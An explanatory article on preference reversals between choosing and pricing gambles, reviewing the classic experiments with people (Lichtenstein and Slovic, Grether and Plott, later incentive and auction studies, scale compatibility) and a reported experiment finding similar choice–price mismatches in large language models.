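# Preference reversals between bids and choices, in people and in language models

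## What is a preference reversal between bids and choices?

A preference reversal between bids and choices occurs when a person chooses to play the safer of two gambles but says the riskier one is worth more money, so the two answers conflict about which gamble the person likes better. The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, built pairs of gambles to produce this conflict and found it often among college students. Economists took notice because the standard theory of rational choice rules it out.

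More recently, experimenters have also put the same questions to large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a post on the forum LessWrong, provides the main evidence. It reports the mismatch in four models, from a preregistered experiment (one whose plan the experimenter recorded in advance). The meaning of a reversal is less clear in a model than in a person. A person who reverses may have two steady habits, one for choosing and one for pricing. A model might have something similar, or it might have no settled valuation of a gamble.

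### One pair of bets

A gamble, in this literature, is a list of possible money outcomes with a probability for each. "Bet" and "lottery" mean the same thing. Lichtenstein and Slovic gave this example:

- **P-bet:** a .99 chance to win $4 and a .01 chance to lose $1.
- **$-bet:** a .33 chance to win $16 and a .67 chance to lose $2.

The P-bet takes its name from its high probability of winning, the $-bet from its large prize. To compare them, one can work out the expected value of each, which is the average result per play over a great many plays. The method is to multiply each outcome by its probability and add:

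- P-bet: (.99 × $4) − (.01 × $1) = $3.96 − $0.01 = $3.95
- $-bet: (.33 × $16) − (.67 × $2) = $5.28 − $1.34 = $3.94

The bets' expected values differ by only one cent, but a single play of each is very different: the P-bet is close to a sure $4, while the $-bet loses money two times in three. A person can reasonably prefer either one, so neither choice is a mistake in itself. The problem arises only when the same person favors the other bet in a second answer.

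In the choice task the participant sees both bets and says which one to play. In the pricing task the participant sees one bet alone and states its value in money. Lichtenstein and Slovic had their participants make all their choices first and price the bets one at a time afterwards. Four combinations are possible:

| | Prices the P-bet higher | Prices the $-bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| **Chooses the P-bet** | consistent | standard reversal |
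| **Chooses the $-bet** | opposite reversal | consistent |

Someone makes a standard reversal by choosing the P-bet but later setting a higher minimum selling price for the $-bet, such as $6 compared with $3.80 for the P-bet. Someone makes an opposite reversal by choosing the $-bet but later setting a higher minimum for the P-bet, such as $3.80 compared with $3.50 for the $-bet. Standard reversals were much more common in the 1971 experiments. In *Preference Reversal*, an overview of the research, Braga (2003) treats that imbalance as the phenomenon itself, because people answer with some randomness and scattered mismatches in both directions would not be much of a problem for the theory.

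### Choosing, pricing and expected utility

Expected utility can explain a strong preference for one of these bets over the other, which expected value cannot. The utility of an amount of money is a number for how much the person values ending up with that amount. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each weighted by its probability. According to expected utility theory, people choose the gamble with the higher expected utility. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the person is averse to risk.

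The theory also gives every gamble a certainty equivalent, which is the guaranteed amount the person considers exactly as good as the gamble. For example, suppose an imaginary person has $20, and her utility is the square root of the money she ends up with.

- The P-bet leaves her with $24 or $19. Its expected utility is (.99 × √24) + (.01 × √19), or about 4.894. A sure $23.95 has the same utility, so her certainty equivalent for the P-bet is about $3.95.
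- The $-bet leaves her with $36 or $18. Its expected utility is (.33 × √36) + (.67 × √18), or about 4.823. A sure $23.26 has the same utility, so her certainty equivalent for the $-bet is about $3.26.

She chooses the P-bet, and if she prices honestly she also prices it higher, by 69 cents. Someone who enjoys risk would favour the $-bet in both tasks. Changing the utility curve can change which bet a person prefers, but it cannot make them choose one bet and honestly price the other higher, since both answers depend on the same two expected utilities.

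That holds for selling prices. A selling price is the lowest amount an owner would accept to give up the gamble, and it equals the certainty equivalent. A buying price is the highest amount a person would pay to get the gamble, and it can differ from the certainty equivalent because the buyer plays with less money in hand. Our imaginary person would pay at most about $3.16 for the $-bet, ten cents less than her selling price. Lichtenstein and Slovic point out in a footnote that, with suitable utility curves, such differences permit a reversal between choices and buying prices without violating utility theory. Utility theory does not permit a reversal between choices and selling prices, so selling prices are the cleaner test.

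### The BDM procedure

Anyone who has sold a used car knows why a stated selling price might not be the true minimum. The usual remedy in experiments is the BDM procedure, which takes its name from Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1964), in *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method*. It works like this:

1. The experimenter gives the participant the right to play a gamble.
2. The participant states the lowest price at which she would sell that right.
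3. A random device produces an offer. Lichtenstein and Slovic spun a roulette wheel and looked up the number in a table of offers.
4. If the offer equals or exceeds the stated price, the participant sells and receives the *offer*. If the offer is lower, she keeps the gamble and plays it.

Suppose the $-bet is worth exactly $4 to her, but she states $6 in the hope of getting more. If the wheel produces an offer of $5, she doesn't sell, because the offer is below $6. She then plays a gamble worth $4 to her when she could have had $5 in cash, so overstating costs her $1 by her own valuation. If the offer is $7, she receives $7 whether she stated $4 or $6, and there is no offer for which stating $6 leaves her better off than stating $4.

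Understating her price can also leave her worse off. If she states $3 and the offer is $3.50, she has to sell for 50 cents less than the gamble is worth to her. Her stated price determines whether she sells, but not how much she gets. Lichtenstein and Slovic told participants they could check a price by asking themselves whether they would rather play the bet or receive that amount. If they had no preference, the price was right.

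The argument above treats each offer as a separate decision, but the participant names a single price before she knows the offer. She is therefore choosing a larger gamble, in which some spins of the wheel lead to cash and others lead to playing the bet. Reasoning offer by offer is valid only if her preference between $5 and the bet stays the same when each is one branch of that larger gamble. This is the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which a preference between two gambles does not depend on the parts they have in common. If she violates it, the best price for her to state under BDM may not be her certainty equivalent. Braga remarks that this problem apparently went unnoticed for more than a decade.

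### Why the two answers conflict

Economists mostly assume procedure invariance, the requirement that equivalent ways of asking for a preference give the same ranking. Braga makes it part of the definition of a theory of rational choice. Without it, there may be no single ranking for such a theory to describe.

Now take a person who chooses the P-bet over the $-bet, but who prices the $-bet at $5 and the P-bet at $3. The contradiction takes three lines:

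1. The $-bet is exactly as good as $5, and the P-bet is exactly as good as $3 (the prices are true certainty equivalents).
2. $5 is better than $3 (more money is better).
3. Therefore the $-bet is better than the P-bet (preferences are transitive: if A is at least as good as B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C).

Yet the person chose the P-bet.

Lichtenstein and Slovic explained to some of their participants how such answers could cost them, with a game known as a money pump. The experimenter sells the person the $-bet for $5. He then offers to swap it for the P-bet, and the person agrees, having said that the P-bet is the better one to play. Finally he buys the P-bet back for $3. The person now holds no bet, is $2 poorer, and by the same answers should be willing to go round again. (The game requires the person to buy at the price she named as a seller, so it is a little stricter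 than the three lines above.)

An explanation of reversals has to give up at least one premise of this argument. Hardly anyone wants to give up monotonicity, the premise that more money is better. Without transitivity, a person could actually prefer the P-bet to the $-bet, the $-bet to a sure $4, and a sure $4 to the P-bet. Or the stated prices may not be certainty equivalents, which can happen under BDM when a person's preferences violate independence. Her ranking of the bets could then be transitive, and the error would be only in the measurement.

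Psychologists have mostly challenged procedure invariance. On their view, a person weighs prizes and probabilities differently when she prices than when she chooses, and neither answer is more her "real" preference than the other. The argument also depends on a premise missing from the three lines, that each answer records the preference without error. A carelessly ticked choice or an imprecise price can produce a reversal even if the person's ranking never changed.

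### Asking a language model

A language model receives a text, called the prompt, and writes a reply one small piece at a time. It usually picks each piece at random, according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. The same question can therefore get different answers, so an experimenter who wants to know what a model tends to answer has to ask it many times and count how often each answer appears.

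Researchers normally do this through a programming interface, where each query is a separate call. Chat software sends the earlier messages along with each new one, but a stateless call contains only the current question. A model asked to price the $-bet in a stateless call therefore has no record in its prompt of having chosen the P-bet earlier.

*LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* uses three such questions for each pair: which gamble the model prefers, what selling price it assigns to the P-bet, and what selling price it assigns to the riskier $-bet (called the D-bet in the post). The experimenter asked each question ten times under each set of conditions. The choice share, *p*, is the proportion of choice answers that pick the P-bet. If seven of ten choices go to the P-bet, *p* is .7. The pricing share, *q*, is the proportion of paired prices in which the P-bet is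 priced higher than the $-bet, with ties counted as half. Ten prices for each bet make 100 possible pairings, so if the P-bet is priced higher in 25 of them and the same in 10, *q* is .25 + .05 = .3.

Many current models also have a reasoning setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. The post compares each model's lowest setting with its highest. This comparison is useful but imprecise because, as the post acknowledges, a provider may change several things at once when a user changes the setting.

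Lichtenstein and Slovic identified a reversal by comparing a choice and two prices from one person, who could in principle remember the choice when pricing the bets. With stateless calls, a reversal is a difference between separate batches of answers. If *p* is .7 and *q* is .3, the two questions tend to favour different bets, but no single run of the model has given both answers. A model also does not keep the winnings or regret a missed sale, so even a full description of the BDM procedure in the prompt would not give it the incentive that a paid participant has. Its prices are closer to those in Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, where the students knew that all the bets were imaginary.

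### When one system both recommends and prices

The post illustrates the practical problem with a small business that uses a model to sort sales leads. Lead A has an 80% chance of bringing in a $300 job, and Lead B has a 20% chance of bringing in a $1,400 job. The model recommends calling A first. In a separate session it puts a higher selling price on B. (The post describes the two leads as equal in expected value, which is a slip: A comes to $240 and B to $280.)

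This example is looser than the gambles, because someone might sensibly call A first, since it is quick to close, and still think B is the more valuable lead to own. In that case the two questions are not equivalent and there is no reversal. But if the business means to ask the same thing both times, the lead it favours depends on which question an employee happened to type, and a buyer who noticed could use the money pump against the business.

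This matters more because models are asked both to price options and to choose between them. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, discusses models that rank alternatives and recommend actions, and cites recent work suggesting that the rationality of their outputs varies substantially with the model and with design choices. Researchers also use one kind of answer to infer the other. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) infers a model's willingness to pay from its choices, with systems that act on a user's behalf in mind. Anyone who expects the same model to state those amounts when asked directly for a price is assuming procedure invariance.

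The post advises testing the formats together wherever one system both recommends options and assigns them prices, bids or scores. Testing only the recommendations could show that they are consistent but miss that the prices rank the same options in the opposite order.

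## What did the experiments with people find?

In a 1968 study, Lichtenstein and Slovic noticed that people's choices between bets depended mostly on the probabilities, while the prices people put on bets depended mostly on the money. They therefore predicted preference reversals when one bet had better odds and the other had a bigger prize, with people choosing the first but putting a higher price on the second. They tested this in three experiments. Over the next forty years, other researchers, including economists who doubted the result, tried to eliminate the effect.

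### The 1971 experiments

In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose between the bets in 12 pairs and marked how strongly they preferred each bet they chose. After about an hour of other work, they named a minimum selling price for each bet on its own. They received a payment for taking part, but nobody played any bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic report six pairs that had no bets in common, and say the other six gave virtually identical results. Per 1,000 pairs of bets, the students' answers came out like this:

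- 425 times they chose the P-bet and priced the $-bet higher (a standard reversal).
- 31 times they chose the $-bet and priced the P-bet higher (an opposite reversal).
- 85 times they favored the P-bet in both tasks.
- 459 times they favored the $-bet in both tasks.

The students chose the P-bet 510 times in 1,000, and in 425 of those cases (83%) they later priced the $-bet higher. Of the 490 times they chose the $-bet, they priced the P-bet higher only 31 times (6%). Indifference doesn't explain this, because on a scale from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"), the students rated their preference for the P-bet at 3.10 on average when they later reversed it and 3.06 when they didn't.

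Two other measures of reversals matter when evaluating later experiments that claim to have reduced the effect. The total rate is the share of all pairs with a reversal of either kind, here 42.5% + 3.1% = 45.6%. The asymmetry is the difference between the shares of the two kinds, here 42.5 − 3.1 = 39.4 percentage points. It also equals the share of pairs in which people chose the P-bet (51.0%) minus the share in which they priced it higher (11.6%), because pairs in which people favored the P-bet both times count in both shares and cancel out.

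The second experiment used buying prices. Seventy-four college students took part, and the results cover 66 of them. They chose one bet from each of 49 pairs and then stated the most they would pay to play each bet, again without playing any. Standard reversals became less common and opposite reversals more common, though 46 of the 66 students still had a higher rate of standard reversals than of opposite ones. Prices changed mainly for the $-bets, which students priced on average $3.56 above expected value in the first experiment and a few cents below it in the second.

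People reversed more often with selling prices than with buying prices, even though reversals are inconsistent with utility theory for selling prices and can be consistent with it for buying prices. Lichtenstein and Slovic point out that utility theory does not explain this difference. The second experiment, which used buying prices, also used different and generally smaller bets, so the type of price may not account for the whole difference.

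Across the 49 pairs, the possible losses affected which bet students chose but not how they priced the bets. Students chose the P-bet 73% of the time when the $-bet had the larger possible loss, and 34% of the time when the P-bet did. The winning amounts affected prices instead. The bigger the $-bet's prize relative to the P-bet's, the more students priced the $-bet higher (a correlation of .55 across the pairs), with no effect on choices (−.03). The pair that produced the most standard reversals, from 40 of the 66 students, had a $-bet with both a larger loss and a much larger prize. The $-bet offered $9.20 against a $2 loss, and the P-bet offered $1.10 against a 10-cent loss. An experimenter can therefore raise or lower the reversal rate by picking the bets, so no single rate describes gambles in general.

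In the third experiment, fourteen male undergraduates took part one at a time and played the bets for points, which the experimenter converted at the end into between 80 cents and $8. Each student went through six pairs three times. On the third round, the experimenter reminded him of his earlier answers and asked for a final, binding choice. The students set selling prices in the same way, under the BDM procedure and after practice trials. Even so, the published proportions work out to 27 standard reversals and 4 opposite ones in 84 pairs.

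| 1971 experiment | Standard reversals, as a share of P-bet choices | Opposite reversals, as a share of $-bet choices | Total rate | Asymmetry (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: selling prices, hypothetical | 83% | 6% | 45.6% | 39.4 |
| 2: buying prices, hypothetical | 51% | 27% | 39.8% | 14.4 |
| 3: selling prices, real play | 56% | 11% | 36.9% | 27.3 |

Eleven of the 14 students made at least one standard reversal, and the experimenter interviewed all eleven to try to talk them out of it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only after he explained the money pump, and two refused to change anything. One student, L. F., agreed that he was using two different models for the two tasks but said that "in terms of just betting, they're sound enough. I wouldn't change them."

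### Repetition, and a casino in Las Vegas

Another psychologist, Harold Lindman, published related results the same year. According to Braga, Lindman did not report how often people reversed, but the gamble with the highest average price tended not to be the one people chose most often. Lindman also had people repeat the tasks, and by the sixth time their prices had moved closer to their choices, an early hint that the effect might disappear with practice.

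In 1973 Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated their experiment in a Las Vegas casino with gamblers who were betting their own money, and Braga reports that they got the same results. So the behavior isn't limited to students playing for points or imaginary money. The experiment doesn't show what people would do if they faced the same bets many times and saw what their prices cost them.

### Grether and Plott's attempt to explain it away

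The economists Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, were open about their aim. Braga quotes their description of the experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics." They thought the psychologists' results might have more ordinary causes:

- **Weak incentives.** Careful decisions take effort, and people who gain nothing from accuracy may fall back on crude rules. Even in the third experiment of 1971, the students did not learn how points converted into money until the end.
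- **Income effects.** Participants in the earlier real-money experiments played or sold every bet. Their actual or expected winnings therefore changed as they went along, and someone who feels richer may take more risk.
- **Bargaining habits.** The words "minimum selling price" may prompt people to ask for more than their true minimum, as they would with a real buyer, even though a random offer can't be talked up.

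Grether and Plott reused the bets from the third experiment of 1971 and elicited selling prices with the BDM procedure. To test incentives, they paid one group a flat $7 and let the other group play or sell bets for real money. To deal with income effects, they paid the second group for only one task, drawn at random at the end. This gave people a reason to take every task seriously without letting them build up winnings along the way. Later experimenters widely adopted this payment method.

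To test the bargaining explanation, they ran a second experiment. They asked some participants for the exact dollar amount that would make them indifferent between the money and the bet, rather than for a minimum selling price. The reversal rate hardly changed.

Real money didn't remove the effect either. When people chose the P-bet, they priced the other bet higher 56% of the time in the flat-fee group and 70% of the time in the group playing for money. Grether and Plott concluded that the phenomenon was "even stronger" with incentives.

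Braga shows that this last conclusion depends on how we count reversals. If we leave out ties and cases of indifference, the flat-fee group chose the P-bet 490 times per 1,000 pairs and reversed 290 of those choices, or 59%. The group playing for money chose the P-bet 363 times and reversed 264 of those choices, or 73%. The percentage was higher because people playing for money chose the P-bet less often, even though they made slightly fewer standard reversals. They also made more opposite reversals, 84 per 1,000 compared with 57, so the total number of reversals was almost the same in both groups.

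The result looks quite different when cases are grouped by which bet people priced higher instead of which they chose. When people priced the $-bet higher, they had chosen the P-bet in 39% of cases without incentives and 32% with them. When they priced the P-bet higher, they had chosen the $-bet in 22% of cases without incentives and 46% with them. By this measure, opposite reversals were the more common kind in the group playing for money.

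It makes sense to count reversals from choices if choices reflect what people really prefer and prices are biased, or from prices if the choices are at fault. Nobody had settled which was true, so the total rate and the asymmetry are safer guides, since neither depends on the answer. Incentives didn't change the total rate but cut the asymmetry from 23.3 points to 18.0. Grether and Plott were right that money doesn't make reversals disappear, but their claim that it strengthens them isn't well supported.

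### Bigger prizes and cash on the desk

Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel (1982) thought that Grether and Plott's prizes, from $2 to $40, were too small to hold anyone's attention. They multiplied the amounts by 100 and expressed them in Swiss francs, but this was play money. At the end, the 84 participants divided 2,000 real francs, about 24 each on average, in proportion to their play winnings. Braga notes the irony of using inflated play money to motivate rational decisions, though the real payments were still well above what someone could expect to earn in Grether and Plott's experiment.

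On the four pairs of bets that both studies used, people reversed 45% of their P-bet choices, compared with 67% in Grether and Plott's experiment. The drop is smaller when reversals are counted as a share of all pairs, excluding ties. The total rate was then 30% instead of 37%, and the asymmetry was about 17 points instead of 21. However, the two studies tested different people in different countries.

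They also tested experience. Participants made all their choices and set all their prices, played one decision for real, and then went through everything again. Pommerehne and his colleagues concluded that experience made no significant difference, because the reversal rate among P-bet choices fell only from 54% to 48%. The way they counted matters here too:

| | Standard reversals, as a share of P-bet choices | Opposite reversals, as a share of $-bet choices | Total rate | Asymmetry (points) |
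|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grether and Plott, flat fee | 59.2% | 11.2% | 34.7% | 23.3 |
| Grether and Plott, real incentives | 72.6% | 13.1% | 34.8% | 18.0 |
| Pommerehne and colleagues, first run | 54.2% | 14.0% | 38.1% | 26.9 |
| Pommerehne and colleagues, second run | 47.5% | 13.6% | 26.6% | 9.8 |

(The last two columns come from adding and subtracting the rates that Braga tabulates.) Between the two runs, the total rate fell by almost a third and the asymmetry by almost two thirds, mostly because people chose the P-bet less often. These figures cover only one group of participants, but they suggest that experience had a larger effect than the researchers recognized.

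Robert Reilly ran another study in 1982, after several participants in an earlier experiment told him in casual conversation that they had not really believed in the gains and losses. He therefore put each participant's $4 stake on the desk at the start. Reversals seem to have become less common, but he changed other things at the same time, so it's hard to say how much the cash contributed. Telling participants the expected value of each bet also lowered the reversal rate by a statistically significant amount, but the rate stayed quite high, and standard reversals remained far more common than opposite ones.

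The economist Glenn Harrison argued in 1994 that these incentives were much weaker than they looked. Take the seller from the last section, who values a bet at $4 but states $6. If all offers from $0 to $9.99 are equally likely, she loses only when the offer is between $4 and $6. This happens about one time in five and costs her $1 on average, so her expected loss is about 20 cents. If the experimenter pays out on only one decision in 18, her expected loss is about one cent. Harrison put the average cost of inconsistency in Reilly's experiment at 0.64 cents per decision.

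Braga replies that nobody can observe this cost directly, because nobody can observe the bet's true value. He suspects that Harrison used the stated price of the P-bet as a stand-in for that value, which gives only a minimum cost. Suppose a person prices the $-bet at $6 and the P-bet at $4, but the $-bet is really worth $2 to her. Her expected loss is 80 cents when measured from the true value of $2, but only 20 cents when measured from the P-bet's price of $4.

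Harrison also tried to make mistakes more expensive. His control group, which used Grether and Plott's bets, had a total reversal rate of 45%. When he made the P-bets worth 50 cents more than the $-bets on average, the rate fell to 15%, and with a difference of $1 it fell to 10%. As Braga says, this isn't surprising, because if one bet is good enough, people will both choose it and price it higher. Harrison also restricted the prices that other participants could state. The rate was about 30% when they had to use whole dollars and about 20% when they had to use multiples of $2. The economist Colin Camerer answered that if people could state only one price, there would be no reversals.

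Harrison's most informative change was to halve the range of random offers, which doubles the expected cost of any given mistake. The reversal rate stayed about the same. Braga suggests that people don't notice these costs. Harrison did not report the two kinds of reversal separately, so his results cover only the total rate, not the asymmetry between the two kinds.

### Trading against inconsistent people

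An experimenter can use people's preference reversals to take their money, which shows them a cost they may not have noticed. In 1971 the experimenter only described this technique, called a money pump. Chu and Chu (1990) used this kind of arbitrage on inconsistent participants in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*.

Here is how it would go for an imaginary participant who chose the P-bet, priced the $-bet at $6 and the P-bet at $3.80, and has $20:

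| Trade | Cash afterwards | Bet she holds |
|---|---|---|
| She buys the $-bet for $6 | $14.00 | $-bet |
| She swaps it for the P-bet | $14.00 | P-bet |
| She sells the P-bet for $3.80 | $17.80 | none |

She has lost $2.20 without playing anything. A second round leaves her with $15.60 and a third with $13.40. Losing $2.20 each round is a much clearer signal than an expected loss of one cent.

As their title indicates, Chu and Chu found that reversals subsided. A lower total rate is to be expected, because a person subject to arbitrage loses money through either kind of reversal. If someone chooses the $-bet but prices it at $3.50 and the P-bet at $3.80, the experimenter can run the trades the other way and take 30 cents each time. We therefore can't tell from a fall in the total whether the remaining reversals are still mostly of one kind.

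A money pump also doesn't show which answer was wrong. Our participant can stop her losses by pricing the $-bet at no more than $3.80, by raising her price for the P-bet, or by refusing the swap, which amounts to changing her choice. She could also leave her ranking inconsistent but bring the prices closer together. If she prices the $-bet at $4, she loses only 20 cents a round and may not bother to do anything more. Someone who has just lost $6.60 has good reason to give consistent answers whether or not she has worked out what the bets are worth to her. In *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept in Repeated Markets*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) caution that some of the evidence that such anomalies fade comes from money-pump experiments.

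### Auctions

Markets discipline people more gently, because nobody is trying to exploit a particular person's mistakes. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, had people price bets in a second-price auction, where the winner trades at the runner-up's price instead of her own. Under standard theory, it is best to bid what the bet is worth to you, as in the BDM procedure, but bidders compete with other people instead of a random device. Participants repeated the auction five times and got feedback immediately after each round.

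The usual pattern appeared in the first round of the auction, both with and without financial incentives. After five rounds, people's bids generally agreed with their choices, and the asymmetry between standard and opposite reversals disappeared. This is the most important result from attempts to remove the effect, because the asymmetry makes reversals hard to dismiss as carelessness. Cox and Grether also had people price bets individually under the BDM procedure. The results were similar to the auction's in the first round but different by the fifth. People repeated the BDM task too, so repetition alone can't explain the auction result.

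MacDonald and Huth (1989), in *Individual valuation, market valuation, and the preference reversal phenomenon*, had already tried repeated auctions of this type. They measured both the frequency of reversals and their dollar size, and found that the dollar size shrank. This matters in practice because the difference between the two prices is the amount someone can extract with a money pump.

Auctions with feedback can show people what others think a bet is worth, and some participants may move toward the going price. Their answers would then become more consistent because they had learned about the market. The auction results therefore don't establish that people have consistent preferences all along and discover them through the market.

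### A second look at incentives

In *Preference reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2010) reexamined existing data and found that incentives that reward truthful answers brought people's choices and prices, taken as a group, closer together. They disagreed with the view, which many researchers considered settled by the 2000s, that paying people made little difference. But they accepted that the Las Vegas experiment and Grether and Plott's incentives changed aggregate reversal rates very little.

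Grether and Plott's figures show how both statements can be true. Without incentives, people chose the P-bet in 49.0% of pairs and priced it higher in 25.7%. With incentives, they chose it in 36.3% and priced it higher in 18.3%. The gap between choices and prices narrowed by about five points, even though the total reversal rate stayed at 35%. Five points in one experiment would be weak evidence on its own, but Berg and colleagues describe the effect across the existing data as clear. They say incentives reduce the asymmetry and leave the total rate about the same. They also argue that stable preferences with random error can explain how people behave under truth-revealing incentives.

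In a follow-up, *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2012) tested the effects of playing and payment separately. They compared hypothetical gambles, gambles that people played without being paid, and gambles that people played for money under truth-revealing incentives. Playing without pay shifted the pattern of answers, and payment shifted it further. Berg and colleagues suggest that people use the outcomes to "keep score," so winning matters to them even without money. The hypothetical condition in many experiments therefore lacks both payment and the experience of winning or losing.

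### What holds up, and what depends on the setting

When people choose once between two bets of similar expected value and then state selling prices for them, many choose the P-bet but price the $-bet higher, while far fewer do the opposite. This basic finding is hard to doubt, because psychologists found it with students and casino gamblers, and economists found it while trying to refute it. More recently, Alós–Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (*Preference Reversals*, 2015) replicated it while timing how long people took to choose.

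Most of this evidence, though, comes from comparing an either/or choice with a selling price under the BDM procedure, as Collins and James (2015) observe. The result is robust for that combination. Cox and Grether found fewer reversals with choice tasks than with pricing tasks, both in markets and when people decided alone. Buying prices also weaken the asymmetry, as the second experiment of 1971 suggested, and repeated auctions can remove it.

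People's attitudes to risk also affect reversals. In *Preference Reversals and Induced Risk Preferences*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz used a reward scheme designed to make participants either averse to risk or fond of it. Participants still reversed sometimes, but the usual imbalance between the two kinds of reversal disappeared. The scheme could reduce the total rate dramatically, and could make opposite reversals the more common kind. A strong preference for safety or for risk should push choices and prices in the same direction, which may explain the lower rate. But the switch to opposite reversals is hard to reconcile with the view that pricing always favors the $-bet.

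Wedell and Bockenholt (1990), in *Moderation of Preference Reversals in the Long Run*, described gambles to people as being played once, 10 times or 100 times. They found the usual reversal for single plays and a weaker one for repeated plays. Lichtenstein and Slovic's first pair illustrates a possible reason. A single play of the $-bet loses money two times in three, but someone who plays it a hundred times will almost never finish behind.

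## Why do people choose one bet and price the other higher?

Each explanation of reversals requires rejecting one of the premises from the first section. Psychologists reject procedure invariance, regret theorists reject transitivity, and other economists accept both but say the stated prices aren't certainty equivalents. The psychologists' explanation came first and has the most evidence.

### Starting from the prize

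A price is an amount of money, so someone pricing a bet may start from the money it offers. In Braga's summary, Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people start with the amount they could win, adjust it downwards for the odds, and stop too soon because turning a probability into dollars takes effort.

Their first pair of bets shows why this would inflate one price far more than the other. For someone who values bets at their expected value, the right price for the $-bet is $3.94, $12.06 below its $16 prize. The right price for the P-bet is $3.95, only five cents below its prize. If she makes only nine tenths of each adjustment, she prices the $-bet at about $5.15 and the P-bet at just under $3.96. When choosing between the bets, she doesn't have to name an amount, so she has no reason to start from the prize.

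Scale compatibility is a more general version of this idea. An attribute weighs more when it is in the same units as the answer, whether or not people start from it and adjust. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky tested this without gambles in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*. They gave 77 Stanford students the 1986 market value, in dollars, and the 1987 profit rank of each of twelve large companies. Half predicted each company's 1987 market value in dollars, and the other half predicted its rank by market value. In some pairs of companies, one had the higher dollar figure and the other had the better profit rank. Students predicting dollars favored the company with the higher dollar figure 72% of the time, compared with 39% for students predicting ranks.

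A second study tested whether anchoring alone explained this. University of Oregon students predicted how other students would do in a history course, given each student's letter grade in one course and class rank in another. Those predicting a grade favored the student with the higher letter grade 58% of the time, compared with 42% for those predicting a rank. The researchers then asked a new group just to pick which of two students would get the higher grade, or the higher rank, so that nobody had a number to adjust. The figures were now 56% and 49%. The gap shrank from 16 points to 7 but remained, and Slovic and colleagues accept that anchoring probably contributes when people give numerical answers.

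### A heavier weight on money

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, first published in 1988, put this kind of shift into a formal model. In contingent weighting, the weight of an attribute depends on how the experimenter asks the question. For a bet with probability *P* of winning a prize *X* and nothing otherwise, the model works like this:

- In the choice task, people prefer the bet with the higher *P* × *X*^α.
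- In the pricing task, they put the higher price on the bet with the higher *P* × *X*^β.

If α and β are equal, the two tasks always rank the bets the same way. Scale compatibility implies that β is larger, because prizes and prices are both in dollars.

In this example, the P-bet has a 35/36 chance of winning $4, the $-bet has an 11/36 chance of winning $16, α is .7 and β is .9. The table also shows the sure amount that would have the same score as each bet. In the pricing task, that amount is the stated price.

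| | Score in choice | Sure amount with the same score | Score in pricing | Stated price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P-bet** | 2.57 | $3.84 | 3.39 | $3.88 |
| **$-bet** | 2.13 | $2.94 | 3.71 | $4.29 |

This person chooses the P-bet but prices the $-bet 41 cents higher, which is a standard reversal. The same thing happens whenever α is below log(35/11)/log 4, or about .835, and β is above it. Slovic and colleagues gave these bets to 200 Oregon students, of whom 80% chose the P-bet but only 29% priced it higher.

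In the model, moving from choice to pricing raises the value of the $-bet by 46% and that of the P-bet by less than 1%. The logarithm of the ratio between a bet's pricing and choice values is (1/β − 1/α) × log *P*, which is close to zero when winning is nearly certain and grows as winning becomes less likely. This logarithm is about 20 times larger for a bet with a 10% chance of winning than for one with a 90% chance. The model therefore produces an overpriced $-bet without a special rule for long shots.

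In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) used scale compatibility to explain preference reversals. They estimated the exponents α and β separately for each of 179 people, and β was larger for 87% of them. The hypothesis predicts this, but the estimates partly restate the finding, because anyone who often makes standard reversals will tend to get a larger β. Better tests change something that should matter if the hypothesis is true.

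In one such test, Slovic and colleagues offered 248 students some pairs of bets with cash prizes and others with prizes such as cinema passes and holidays. One P-bet, for instance, gave an 89% chance of a week's free cinema, and the $-bet paired with it gave a 33% chance of a month's. The students chose the P-bet about equally often with both kinds of prize, 63% for cash and 66% for the others. But they priced the P-bet higher in 33% of the cash pairs and 54% of the other pairs, and standard reversals fell from 41% with cash to 24% with the other prizes. The remaining reversals aren't a serious problem for the hypothesis, since people can still put a rough dollar value on a prize such as a trip to Hawaii.

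Another test removed the risk by using delayed payments, such as $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. Students chose the earlier payment 74% of the time but gave it the higher cash value only 25% of the time. They reversed in this direction in 52% of cases and in the other direction in 3%. Explanations based on how people handle probabilities can't account for this result.

The mismatch between choices and prices depended on having to answer in dollars, because seeing the options separately wasn't enough to produce it. People see both options when they choose but price them one at a time, which might have led them to give more weight to the amount of money when pricing. To test this, the researchers had another 184 students rate the attractiveness of each delayed payment from 0 to 20, again one at a time. The students chose the earlier payment 75% of the time and rated it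 higher 76% of the time.

Compatibility doesn't explain everything, though. In the experiment with 200 students, each student also filled in missing probabilities or prizes to make two bets equally attractive. For example, a student might be asked what chance of winning $125 is as good as a 33/36 chance of winning $50. If the answer was higher than the $-bet's actual probability, the researchers inferred that the student preferred the P-bet. Compatibility alone would predict that filling in probabilities favors the P-bet, filling in prizes favors the $-bet, and direct choice falls in between. The P-bet won 73% of the time when students filled in probabilities, about half the time when they filled in prizes, and 76% of the time in direct choice.

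Slovic and colleagues concluded that a second effect, which they call prominence, pushes choices toward the P-bet. People give extra weight to the more important attribute when they choose, and for bets that attribute seems to be the probability of winning. They write that they had previously seen no reason to think probability mattered more than money, but the data made them reconsider. The explanation is plausible, but they added it after seeing a result that compatibility alone did not predict.

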